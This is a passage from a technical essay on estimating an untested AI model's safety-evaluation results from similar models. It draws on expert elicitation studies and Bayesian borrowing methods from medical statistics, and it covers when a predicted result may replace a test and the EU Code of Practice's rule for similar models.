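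Four and a half months later, the researchers sent the same questions by post, and three of the four scientists replied. For pupils with autism, the intraclass correlation of their best estimates was 0.22, where 0.6 would count as moderate. For the other pupils, the calculation gave no sensible value. Two scientists' answers to the check question implied a negative correlation, which contradicted all their other answers. The sticker distributions were more consistent, although one scientist had drawn a shape with the stickers instead of a histogram.

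The intraclass correlation of 0.22 could easily be wrong, because it comes from three people and its interval runs from −0.27 to 1. The scientists also took the retest alone, without a facilitator to explain the questions. And an intraclass correlation can be low because the experts agree, which leaves few lasting differences between them to detect. A better measure for pooling would be how much each expert's σ_δ changes between sessions. If an expert gives 0.45 in March and 0.9 in July for the same pair of models, the prior loses most of its usefulness.

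Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues then compared the scientists' answers with school records. For pupils with autism, the scientists largely agreed on a strong correlation, with a pooled average of 0.66. The records of eleven pupils gave a correlation of 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.67, which only just includes the scientists' average. Combining the scientists' prior with the records lowered the estimate only to 0.59, because eleven pupils provide so little information. A confident panel's prior would similarly outweigh the results of a short test of an AI model.

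### Forecasting from rated analogies

The best evidence that judged similarity can improve forecasts comes from forecasting conflicts between people and organisations. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. Some experts just gave a forecast. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derived a forecast from these answers, much as an analyst would combine source models' results to predict an untested model's.

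Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the experts thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

The gain is substantial, but it came from the procedure as a whole. Listing past cases and recalling how they ended may have helped even if the similarity ratings added nothing. The experts behind the 60% figure may also have already been better forecasters. Still, the result gives an evaluator a reason to recruit people who have worked directly with the source models, and to ask them for several sources instead of one. Even with the improvement, the procedure was unreliable, since more than half of the structured forecasts were wrong.

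### Two groups with the same evidence

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts on AI and cybersecurity to make a similar inference from a known test result to an unknown quantity. The study used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Organisers of hacking contests had recorded the fastest human team's time on each task. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware. The researchers told them that the probability without AI was 25%.

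The experts worked in two groups, with people from the same organisation split between them. Both groups received the same information and followed the same steps: a private estimate, five minutes of discussion and a final private estimate. Two experts left halfway and the researchers excluded two others who had misread the question, so only five people's answers remain for the harder tasks. The table gives the range of final answers in each group.

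| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

On the easiest task, the two groups gave almost the same answers. On the hardest, experts within each group agreed closely, but the groups were more than 30 percentage points apart. If the question has one right answer, at least one group was badly wrong. Researchers who had run only Group B would have seen two experts settle on exactly 38% and might have taken their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

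Discussion probably helped to create the agreement. One member of Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. Group A's estimates for Just Another Pickle Jail narrowed from 40–60% to 55–60%. The groups also settled on different views of what mattered. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated puzzles are little like the messy work of a real attack. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted the question from whether a task was hard to whether it was "representative of a real network environment". In Goodman's terms, this expert was now comparing puzzles and attacks in a different respect.

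Experts were told which outcome to estimate the probability of, but they still asked how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some of the gap may therefore come from people answering different questions. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Listing source models by size or release date could have a similar effect.

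### Human and machine estimators

In a larger study later in 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues built models of nine kinds of attack. They recruited nine of the 43 experts they approached to estimate how AI would change one of these, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, giving a best guess and a range for each quantity before and after a workshop discussion.

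Pooling depends on experts judging their own uncertainty well, which the study tested indirectly. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason for doubt and should give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers correlated the width of the ranges with the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts evidently gave wider ranges when their answers were unusual, while others barely did. An analyst who treated all nine experts' ranges as equally reliable would trust some of them too much. The test checks only coherence, and Murray and colleagues note that every expert might be far from the true value.

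The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. Some experts also seemed inattentive. One gave a value that was a third of the stated level without AI, and another gave the same estimate for tasks of every difficulty.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The five roles agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which is to be expected because they all ran on the same model and could share its errors. Claude's estimates were also sometimes incoherent. For example, it predicted that a model would help attackers less if it could solve a harder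 task, although the instructions said that this model could solve all the easier ones too.

Claude's probability estimates were close to the human experts', but this agreement would be evidence of accuracy only if the experts were accurate, and there is little data to check their estimates against. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that quantitative AI risk models are hard to validate because so few recorded harms can be tied directly to AI.

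These studies of cybersecurity experts show that experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. However, neither group judged how similar two AI systems are. Their second estimates also don't measure repeatability, because the experts gave them after a discussion, and changing an answer after hearing a good argument isn't inconsistency.

### A study of repeated judgements

Evaluation results are much easier to check than the effects of AI on crime, so experts' similarity judgements can be tested directly. Chan proposes a general form for such tests, the prediction evaluation. Someone sees a model's results on some evaluations, predicts its results on others without being able to run them, and receives a grade once the results are in. To test similarity judgements, the organisers would instead reveal one model's result and ask experts to predict another's.

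The organisers would first write a new set of harmful prompts, because experts may remember published scores from an old test. They would run the prompts on about 60 models and keep the results secret. At the price Helm and colleagues paid, sending 1,000 prompts to each of the 60 models would cost about $40, though the largest models would cost more. Experts' time is scarcer than money. In the ransomware study, one expert could have to make 50 estimates, and the whole process took weeks or months.

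Each expert would receive about 50 pairs of models. For each pair, the expert would see the source model's result and a page of facts about the target model, then give a best estimate and a range for the target's attack success rate. Some pairs should have the same developer, some the same base model but different safety training, and some only a similar level of capability. Researchers could then tell from the errors whether experts always relied on one of these features.

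Three months later, the same experts would judge the same pairs again. Until then they shouldn't see any results or discuss their answers, since either would give them a good reason to change their minds. For a few pairs, the organisers could swap the source and the target to test whether the experts overrate similarity when the better-known model comes second. After the second round, the experts could discuss the pairs in two separate groups and answer once more. A gap between the groups like the one over Frog WAF would be a reason not to rely on any single panel.

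The second round should come after a major new release. Experts' judgements of pairs unrelated to the new model should stay roughly the same. If they change, the new model may be affecting them, as Norway affected the students' view of Austria. The new model would also be an ideal target for the experts' forecasts, provided they make them before anyone has run the test on it.

The organisers would then need a scoring rule that rewards honest ranges. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* describes a related approach, which treats each expert's distribution as a prior and ranks the experts by how well these priors predict new data. A simple choice here is the logarithmic score. If an expert's forecast has mean m and standard deviation v on the logit scale, with v including the test's sampling error, and the result is y, the score without constants is

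−ln v − (y − m)² / 2v².

Experts get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose two experts both forecast a rate of 10%, but the more confident one sets v at 0.25 and the other sets it at 0.75. If the result is 11%, the more confident expert scores 1.0 higher than the other, but if it is 20%, the more confident expert scores 3.6 lower.

A single pair can't show that a σ_δ was wrong, because even very similar models occasionally differ a lot. Over many pairs, the organisers can divide each error by the stated v and check whether the results have a standard deviation of about 1. With 50 independent pairs, they could estimate that standard deviation to within about 20%. If it were 2, the experts' ranges would be half as wide as they should be, and their 95% ranges would contain the truth only about 67% of the time.

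Experts could pass that check without being able to tell which pairs are more similar, because giving every pair the same well-chosen σ_δ would also pass it. The organisers should score the experts against this constant spread, using the same central forecasts for both. If the experts do no better, their judgements of which models are more alike add nothing, even if their ranges are well calibrated on average. Chan suggests also comparing the experts with a control group that knows only basic facts about the models, such as their size and training compute. Experts who couldn't beat that group would have no useful special knowledge of the models.

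Underestimating how dangerous a model is may also do more harm than overestimating it, since an underestimate can lead to the model's release. Chan warns that penalising underestimates more heavily would encourage forecasters to exaggerate. The organisers could avoid this by keeping the logarithmic score and separately reporting how often a model turned out more dangerous than the top of the expert's range.

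## What can be done when the similarity judgement may be wrong

Most safeguards that medical statisticians use against a wrong similarity judgement compare the source with the target once some target results are available. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, reviewed 218 methods for applying results from one group of patients to another and found that 164 reduce the source's influence when its data disagree with the target's.

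In the earlier example, model A complied with 40 of 400 harmful prompts, and an expert's difference spread of 0.45 put the rate of the untested model B between 4% and 22%. Suppose the evaluator now sends B 50 of these prompts and it complies with 15, or 30%. Statisticians speak of prior-data conflict when the target's data would be surprising if the prior were right. A simple measure of it is

Z = (y_B − y_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_δ² + σ_B²),

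where y_A and y_B are the two scores in logits and σ_A and σ_B are their standard errors. Here Z is 2.4. If the expert's σ_δ were right, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

The plain similarity prior does not account for this warning. It gives an estimate of about 22% for B, with a 95% range of 15% to 32%. This estimate puts 29% of the weight on the prior and the rest on B's own test. A longer test would increase the test's share, but a bigger disagreement between the test result and the prior would not.

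### Power priors

A power prior weakens the source's data by raising their likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior for θ_B ∝ L(θ_B | A's data)^a₀ × π₀(θ_B).

L is the likelihood and π₀ is the prior before anyone looked at A, which is usually almost flat. If a₀ is 1, the analysis treats A's prompts as if B had answered them, and if it is 0, the analysis ignores them. With a single source, a fixed power prior is the similarity prior in another form. The two match when

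a₀ = 1 / (1 + σ_δ²/σ_A²),

which is 12% in the example, so the estimate for B is again 22%.

The analyst has to estimate a₀ from the data to get any protection against a wrong similarity judgement. One method that Wang and colleagues describe sets a₀ to the value that makes the target's result most probable. For B this value is 1.6%, so A's 400 prompts count as only about six, and the estimate rises to 29%.

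The same method can also borrow far too much. If B had complied with 7 of the 50 prompts, the method would have set a₀ to 1 and treated the two models as identical, giving a range of 8% to 14%. But two models that differ can easily score that close by chance when one of the tests is short. The expert's σ_δ of 0.45 meant that the models probably differ, and this version of the power prior ignores that judgement.

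### Robust mixture priors

A robust mixture prior keeps the expert's judgement but allows for the possibility that it is badly wrong. It gives a weight w to the similarity prior and the remaining 1 − w to a vague prior. Once the target has data, Bayes' rule changes the weight to

w* = w f_s / ( w f_s + (1 − w) f_v ),

where f_s is the probability density that the similarity prior gave to the observed result, and f_v is the density that the vague prior gave to it. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) interprets the new weight as a measure of which assumption the data support.

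Suppose the evaluator starts with a weight of 80% on the similarity prior and 20% on a vague prior with the same mean and a variance of 4. The vague prior gave B's result 3.7 times as much density as the similarity prior did, so the weight on the similarity prior falls to about 52%. The estimate rises from 22% to about 26%, and the range becomes 16% to 41%. If B had complied with 5 of 50 prompts, the same rate as A, the weight on the similarity prior would have risen to 92%.

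The result also depends on the variance of the vague prior. With a variance of 100 instead of 4, the weight after the test would be 81%, so the conflict would have no visible effect. Such a prior puts so much of its probability on extreme rates that it predicts almost any actual result badly. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) therefore recommends choosing the weight and the variance together, and shows that many combinations give practically the same answer. In the example, a variance of 100 with a starting weight of 50% also gives a final weight of 52% and an estimate of 26%.

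A starting weight of 80% therefore means little by itself. Wang, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, make this point with an asthma trial in adolescents that borrows from adults. Depending on the vague prior, the starting weight had to be 12.5%, 4.3% or 0.14% to produce the same trial design. Their alternative removes the vague prior and uses the conflict measure directly:

logit(w*) = logit(w) − Z²/2.

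The weight can then never rise above its starting value, which gives the evaluator a cap that is easy to explain to others. For model B, the weight would fall from 80% to 20%, and the estimate would be 28%. The US FDA researchers who proposed this version found that a carefully tuned ordinary mixture performs about equally well. Their version has a setting that is easier to interpret.

### Letting a group not belong

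With several sources, one unusual model can worsen the predictions for all the others. The four chat models in the earlier hierarchical example had attack success rates between 7% and 18%. If we add a fifth that was fine-tuned to stop refusing and complies with 30 of 50 prompts, the estimated between-group spread rises from 0.43 to about 1.15, because an ordinary hierarchical model uses a single spread for all groups. The predicted range for the next untested chat model then widens from between 5% and 25% to between 2% and 72%.

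The exchangeable-or-not model, which statisticians call ExNex, gives each group its own chance of not belonging with the rest:

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²) with probability p_j,

θ_j ~ Normal(m_j, v_j²) with probability 1 − p_j.

The second line is a separate, vague prior for group j. Bayes' rule updates p_j in the same way as the mixture weight. If p_j starts at 80% and μ and τ keep the values estimated from the four ordinary models, the chance that the fifth model belongs with them falls below 1%. The fifth model then has almost no influence on μ and τ, so the predicted range for another ordinary chat model stays close to 5%–25%. The evaluator still has to decide whether the next model is ordinary.

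Pairwise exchangeability models ask a narrower question about every pair of groups: do they share one true rate, or are their rates unrelated? Suppose models A and B have s_A and s_B compliances and f_A and f_B refusals, and p is the prior probability that they share a rate. The probability after seeing the data is

p M₁ / ( p M₁ + (1 − p) M₀ ), with

M₁ = β(a + s_A + s_B, b + f_A + f_B) / β(a, b),

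M₀ = β(a + s_A, b + f_A) β(a + s_B, b + f_B) / β(a, b)².

Here β is the beta function, and a and b describe the prior for each rate (½ is a common choice for both). If p starts at 80%, the results for A and B reduce it to 5%, and the estimate for B is just under 30%. The drop is much larger than in the mixture because here A and B share a rate only if their rates are exactly equal. Any two AI models are unlikely to have exactly equal rates, so long enough tests would separate any pair, however similar.

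*Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (Kane, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib in six groups of patients. Each pair of groups started with a 50% probability of being exchangeable. Tumours shrank in 8 of 19 lung cancer patients and 6 of 14 patients with two rare blood-cell disorders, and the probability for that pair rose to 94%. It fell to 0.2% for lung cancer and the colorectal group on vemurafenib alone, where none of the ten patients responded. The bile duct group, where one of eight patients responded, ended at 64% with that colorectal group and 54% with thyroid cancer, so it remained largely uncertain which groups it resembled.

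An AI evaluator could replace the 50% with an expert's judgement for each pair. *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (Zheng and Wason, 2019) sets each pair's weight without expert judgement, using the distance between the two groups' estimates, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For A and B the distance is 0.99, so the analysis would borrow almost nothing from A.

### When the target has no results

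All these methods use the target's own results to detect a bad judgement. Before B's test there is no y_B, so Z has no value and f_s and f_v have no result to score. The mixture weight stays at 80%, the probabilities in the exchangeable-or-not and pairwise models stay where the analyst set them, and Zheng and Wason's distance can't be calculated. These methods therefore can't correct a wrong judgement about an untested system. Wang and colleagues excluded papers that had no main results from the target population, so none of the 218 methods in their review addresses this situation.

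A mixture can still make the prediction better reflect uncertainty about the similarity judgement. The probability that untested B complies with more than 30% of prompts rises from about 1 in 400 with the plain similarity prior to about 1 in 20 with the 80–20 mixture, and the 95% range widens from 4%–22% to 1%–53%. However, the centre stays at 10%, and the evaluator must base the 20% on evidence other than B's results, such as how often experts have been badly wrong about other models.

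A few probes of the target change this quickly. The table shows what happens if B complies with 30% of the prompts in tests of different lengths. (The calculation is rough for the shortest test.)

| Prompts sent to B | Estimate with plain similarity prior | Weight left on similarity prior in the mixture | Estimate with mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | 77% | 17% |
| 20 | 18% | 68% | 21% |
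| 50 | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| 200 | 27% | 36% | 29% |

Ten prompts hardly change the weight, but they raise the estimate by more than half, mostly because the estimate responds to data even under the plain prior. The mixture adds the most at around 50 prompts. At 200 prompts, B's own results largely determine the estimate, whichever prior the evaluator chose. Probes therefore protect better than a more sophisticated prior whenever someone can run the model. Ten or twenty capability scores would help in the same way.

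### Checking the source before using it

Some mistakes can be found without any target results, because they concern how the source's results were produced. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (Pan, 2026) recommends looking for these before any statistical borrowing. The analyst defines the quantity to be estimated, compares the source with that definition, and then uses the source as it is, repairs it or excludes it. If the source is kept, the analyst then uses a method such as a robust mixture to set its weight.

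Pan tested this order in simulated drug trials with 50 treated patients, 25 controls and up to 250 controls from outside the trial. In one scenario, the outside records misclassified 20% of non-responders as responders. With 250 outside controls, merging all the data biased the estimated treatment effect by 12.1 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 60.8% of the time. A robust mixture reduced the bias to 4.8 points, and excluding the faulty records reduced it to 0.6 points.

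Pan also constructed two outside sources that both recorded a 37% response rate. The true rate had drifted in one source, while in the other it was 30% and the records were faulty. The mixture treated both sources alike, as any method must if it uses only the recorded outcomes.

In AI evaluations, a grader that labels some refusals as compliance resembles the faulty records, and the wording of a grader's instructions can change a model's measured rate by more than 20 points. If the evaluator has A's original answers, they can grade them again with the instructions intended for B. If only A's score is available and the grader is known to be different, Pan's rule would exclude the score. A different mix of requests is easier to correct, because the evaluator can compare the models on each kind of request separately and then combine the rates in the proportions expected for B. In Pan's simulation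 of a similar imbalance between patients, this kind of adjustment cut the bias from 1.9 to 0.8 points with the largest outside sample but didn't help with the smallest.

A source can pass the check and still mislead. One trial design was meant to hold the rate of false claims that the drug worked to 2.5%. When the outside response rate was 15% instead of the trial's 30%, for reasons the analyst could not know, increasing the outside sample from 50 to 250 lowered the mixture's weight on it from 50% to 45% but raised the rate of false claims from 6.6% to 10%. The larger sample made the misleading part of the prior narrower, which outweighed the small drop in weight. Sending model A more prompts has a similar but weaker effect, as long as the analyst keeps σ_δ in the prior.

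When the source really was comparable, borrowing from it with the mixture reduced the mean squared error by 21% to 42%, depending on the size of the outside sample.

Other recent papers on borrowing give similar advice. Wang, Wu and Chen intend their cap for use only after someone has judged the two populations comparable. Wang and colleagues recommend fixed borrowing only with strong outside evidence of similarity, and adaptive methods when similarity is uncertain. If the doubt is serious, they suggest that using the target's data alone may be preferable, but an untested model has no such data. They also found no agreed way to assess similarity and few direct comparisons between competing methods.

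*The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* (Niazi, 2026) reports that the FDA's draft guidance asks researchers to fix and justify the prior in advance and to test how far the conclusion depends on it. An evaluator can do this even for an untested model. In the example, the top of B's range reaches 30% when σ_δ is 0.67. If a rate of 30% would change the decision about B, the evaluator can ask the expert whether a spread of 0.67 can be ruled out. For comparison, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 typically differed by 0.76.

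### Hiding results that are already known

An evaluator can backtest a pooling method to see how well it works. They hide one tested model's result, predict it from the other models' results, compare the prediction with the actual result, and repeat this for every tested model. This tests the whole method, including the expert's judgements, the mixture weight and the vague prior.

A backtest can also choose the mixture weight. For hidden result i, let d_i be the difference between the target's measured score and its forecast, σ_i the expert's difference spread, and s_i² the sampling variance of the source and target scores combined. The analyst picks the w that maximises

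Σ ln[ w φ(d_i; σ_i² + s_i²) + (1 − w) φ(d_i; 4 + s_i²) ],

where φ(d; v) is the height at d of a normal curve with mean zero and variance v. If nearly all the errors are about as large as the experts expected, w will be close to 1, and a few enormous errors will pull it down. Rare failures are hard to rule out in this way. Fifty good judgements in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

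Averages from a backtest can hide the cases that matter most. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos withheld half of each model's scores, the median percentage error was below 15% for 74 of the 84 models, but the other ten were much harder to predict. An evaluator should check what the hard-to-predict models have in common before trusting the method on a new one.

If the evaluator tests the method by hiding one model at a time, that model's close relatives remain among the sources, so the method may look better than it would on a model from an unfamiliar developer. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) uses a stricter design for 34 models from ten laboratories. It hides one laboratory at a time, fits a regression to the others and predicts the hidden laboratory's scores on GPQA, the science test, from its software engineering scores. An evaluator who expects to forecast new releases should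 also hide everything published after a chosen date. The expert's judgements should exclude anything learned after that date too, but this can't be enforced.

### Learning the usual difference from earlier pairs

Results from earlier pairs of models can replace part of the expert's judgement. If evaluators have tested many models and their successors, the sizes of the differences between each model's results and its successor's show what σ_δ should usually be. Zocholl, Götte and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* for trials that look for the highest dose of a cancer drug that children can tolerate. These trials are tiny, so their designers want to borrow information from the trial in adults. The prediction for children starts from the adult results for the same drug, but results for other drugs already tested in both groups determine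 how much to borrow.

This separation is useful because the earlier drugs can have completely different safe doses. The method assumes only that the new drug's adult and child results are about as similar to each other as the earlier drugs' were. The similarity estimate runs from 0 to 1 and is used as the weight in a robust mixture prior.

In the simulations, the quality of the similarity estimate depended heavily on the number of earlier drugs. With three drugs and 30 patients per trial, the estimate barely moved from its starting value of 0.5, but with twenty drugs and 100 patients per trial, it came close to 0 or 1 when it should have. Zocholl and colleagues then simulated new trials with 12 children, following an adult trial with 40 patients, in 16 scenarios. They report that mixture weights learned from seven earlier drugs never did worse than a default weight of 50% and did moderately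 better in five scenarios. In all five, the right dose was the same for children and adults, so the extra borrowing happened to help. Borrowing everything from adults was riskier, and it hardly ever found the right dose in one scenario where children could tolerate a higher dose than adults.

In the same study, widening the adult-based prior was less reliable than mixing it with a vague one, and it needed extra tuning. This suggests that an AI evaluator who is unsure of σ_δ should keep a separate vague component in the prior rather than only making σ_δ somewhat larger.

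For AI models, the simplest version estimates σ_δ from n earlier pairs on the same test:

σ_δ² = (1/n) Σ (d_i² − s_i²).

Here d_i is the difference between the two measured scores in pair i. Subtracting s_i² removes the part of the difference due to sampling error. If the targets usually scored higher than the sources, the analyst should shift the forecast by the average difference and measure the spread around that average. This would replace the assumption that differences average zero, which failed badly for models moving from English to Telugu.

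Three pairs are also too few to estimate σ_δ precisely. If sampling error is negligible, a 95% interval for σ_δ runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times its estimate with three independent pairs, 0.66 to 2.0 times with seven, and 0.77 to 1.4 times with twenty. Pairs in a large collection share models, so they contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would. In Helm and colleagues' collection of 82 models, a single unusual model would appear in 81 pairs.

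Past errors can also correct an expert who is consistently overconfident, without discarding the expert's view of which pairs are closer. The analyst multiplies every σ_i by a factor c, where

c² = Σ (d_i² − s_i²) / Σ σ_i².

Suppose the expert who compared A and B gave a spread of 0.45 for each of 30 earlier pairs. The observed differences had a typical size of 0.75, including sampling error of 0.25. The corrected spread is √(0.75² − 0.25²), or 0.71, so c is 0.71/0.45, or about 1.6. With this correction, B's predicted range before its test would have been 3% to 32% instead of 4% to 22%, which would have included a true rate of 30%.

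Language models that act as experts may need a much larger correction. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) cites a study by Hobor and colleagues in which eleven language models gave 95% intervals that contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the intervals would have to be about 3 to 17 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. The paper's own method keeps the language model's central estimate and either rescales the spread using data or adds a robust mixture.

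### Why a new kind of model escapes the calibration

A σ_δ learned from earlier pairs is right for a new pair only if the new pair is exchangeable with the earlier ones. Learning σ_δ therefore replaces the expert's assumption about two models with an assumption about how new pairs relate to earlier ones. Zocholl and colleagues accept that their assumption is strong. They write that if it fails, their method will perform like a weak prior or a strong one, "whichever would be worse in the corresponding situation".

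The similarity estimate also depends on which earlier pairs are chosen. In a case study, Zocholl and colleagues compared Caucasian and Japanese patients on six cancer drugs. For one of the two features of the dose curve, four drugs gave similar results in both groups and two gave very different ones, so the similarity estimate stayed at about 0.5. It rose when they removed those two drugs. An AI evaluator could likewise raise the estimate by leaving out model pairs that seem untypical, and could always find a plausible reason for doing so.

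A new kind of model can fall far outside the calibration. On OR-Bench, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B differs from its relative Qwen-2.5-32B by more than 3 logits, over four times the corrected spread of 0.71. An evaluator who had learned σ_δ from pairs of ordinary chat models would have considered such a gap practically impossible, and more pairs of the same kind would only have made the evaluator more certain of this.

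Holding out a whole model family partly imitates this problem, and the accuracy of the predictions depends on whether any results from the held-out models are available. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicted models' full benchmark scores from their answers to a tenth of the questions. When it held out all the models of one family, such as Llama or Qwen, accuracy fell only slightly for almost every method. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tried to predict which of two routes of attack would work better on a model. With no observations from the model's family, the predictions did worse than a simple baseline. Choosing the route after one direct trial of each gave an attack success rate of 41.3%, and ten trials raised it to 44.7%, compared with 46.5% if the better route were always known.

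## When a predicted result may replace a test

Suppose an evaluator may clear model B for release only if its true attack success rate is at most 20%. Nobody has tested B, so the evaluator has only model A's rate of 10% and the expert's difference spread σ_δ of 0.45. The chance that B is over the limit is

P(B > 20%) = 1 − Φ( [logit(0.20) − logit(0.10)] / √(σ_A² + σ_δ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The gap between 10% and 20% is 0.81 logits and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the chance is about 5%. Doubling σ_δ raises it to about 19%.

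| Difference spread σ_δ | Expert's 90% range for B if A's rate is exactly 10% | Chance that B exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% to 13% | 0.1% |
| 0.45 | 5% to 19% | 5% |
| 0.61 | 4% to 23% | 10% |
| 0.76 | 3% to 28% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 2% to 33% | 19% |

An evaluator who accepts a risk of up to 10% would skip the test at a σ_δ of 0.45 and run it at 0.9. The decision changes at 0.61. To raise σ_δ that far, the expert would only have to say 4% to 23% instead of 5% to 19%, or give the original range with 78% confidence instead of 90%. ODYSSEY's clinicians differed in confidence by more than that.

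### When a test is worth its cost

The acceptable risk should depend on what the test costs and what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that B is over the limit, L the loss from releasing it if it is, and C the cost of the test. If the evaluator would otherwise release B, and the test reliably shows which side of the limit B is on, testing is worthwhile when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

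If a test costs $10,000 and the possible loss from skipping it is $100,000, the evaluator should test when the probability of that loss is above 10%. At a σ_δ of 0.45, the expected loss from skipping the test is about $4,600, which is less than the test costs, so the evaluator should skip it. At a σ_δ of 0.9, the expected loss is about $19,000, so the evaluator should run the test.

The evaluator could instead restrict B without testing it, which would waste M if B is safe. The test is then worth its cost only if C is less than both pL and (1 − p)M. When B is very likely to be over the limit, a test may be unnecessary because the evaluator would restrict B anyway. An unreliable test is worth less. If it detects only half of the models over the limit, it prevents only half of the expected loss.

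For tests made up of single prompts, testing is nearly always the better choice under the rule. Even with a σ_δ of 0.2, skipping the test has an expected loss of about $90 in this example, while running 1,000 prompts would cost less than a dollar at the price Helm and colleagues paid.

### Ranking tests instead of waiving them

An evaluator with a limited budget can also use the predictions to decide which models to test first, ranking them by pL/C. Suppose there are two more untested models, C and D, each with its own source model tested on 400 prompts. The costs and possible losses are the same for all three untested models.

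| Untested model | Source's rate | Judged σ_δ | Chance of exceeding 20% | Chance if every σ_δ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15% | 0.3 | 15% | 29% |
| B | 10% | 0.45 | 5% | 19% |
| D | 5% | 0.65 | 1% | 12% |

A 10% threshold waives the tests of B and D if the expert's spreads are right, but it should waive none if the spreads are half as large as they should be. The ranking is the same in both cases. If the sources' sampling error is negligible, multiplying every σ_δ by the same factor divides every model's distance from the limit, in standard deviations, by that factor, so the order doesn't change. Experts who are all equally overconfident can therefore still produce a good ranking.

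Mistakes in ranking models for testing also tend to do less damage than mistakes in waiving tests. A dangerous model ranked too low is still tested eventually, and the result shows the evaluator that the similarity judgement was wrong. If the evaluator waives the test, the mistake can go unnoticed because there is no result to check the prediction against.

Ranking is less reliable when the expert misjudges one pair much more than the others, which could easily happen with the Qwen and DeepSeek models that share a base model. If the budget runs out halfway down the list, testing is in effect waived for every model below that point.

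### The EU's rule for similar models

The main existing rule that lets similarity replace some testing is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI only the safety and security part.

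That part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models and their "systemic risks", which include helping people to make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. For each such risk, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know enough about the reference model, a condition that the developer's own models are assumed to meet, and must have no other good reason to think the reference model's risk unacceptable.

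The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
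- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference. A model with no results can't qualify, because the second condition requires benchmark scores. The rule excuses a developer from some expensive obligations on the basis of inexpensive tests and judgement.

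| Obligation | When the developer is excused |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | The model has the status for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | The model has the status for the risk in question |
| Update the report on its most capable models every six months | The model has the status for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report on the model, where otherwise needed | The model has the status |
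| Publish a summary of its safety framework, where otherwise needed | All the developer's models have the status |

The developer decides whether a model qualifies. It still has to assess the model and send a report explaining why the model meets each condition to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve the claim before release. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, and the interim report doesn't have to explain why the model meets the conditions.

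If the reference model no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or complete whatever it had skipped. Similarity can also add to the developer's obligations. The Code lists a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model among its example reasons to update a model's report.

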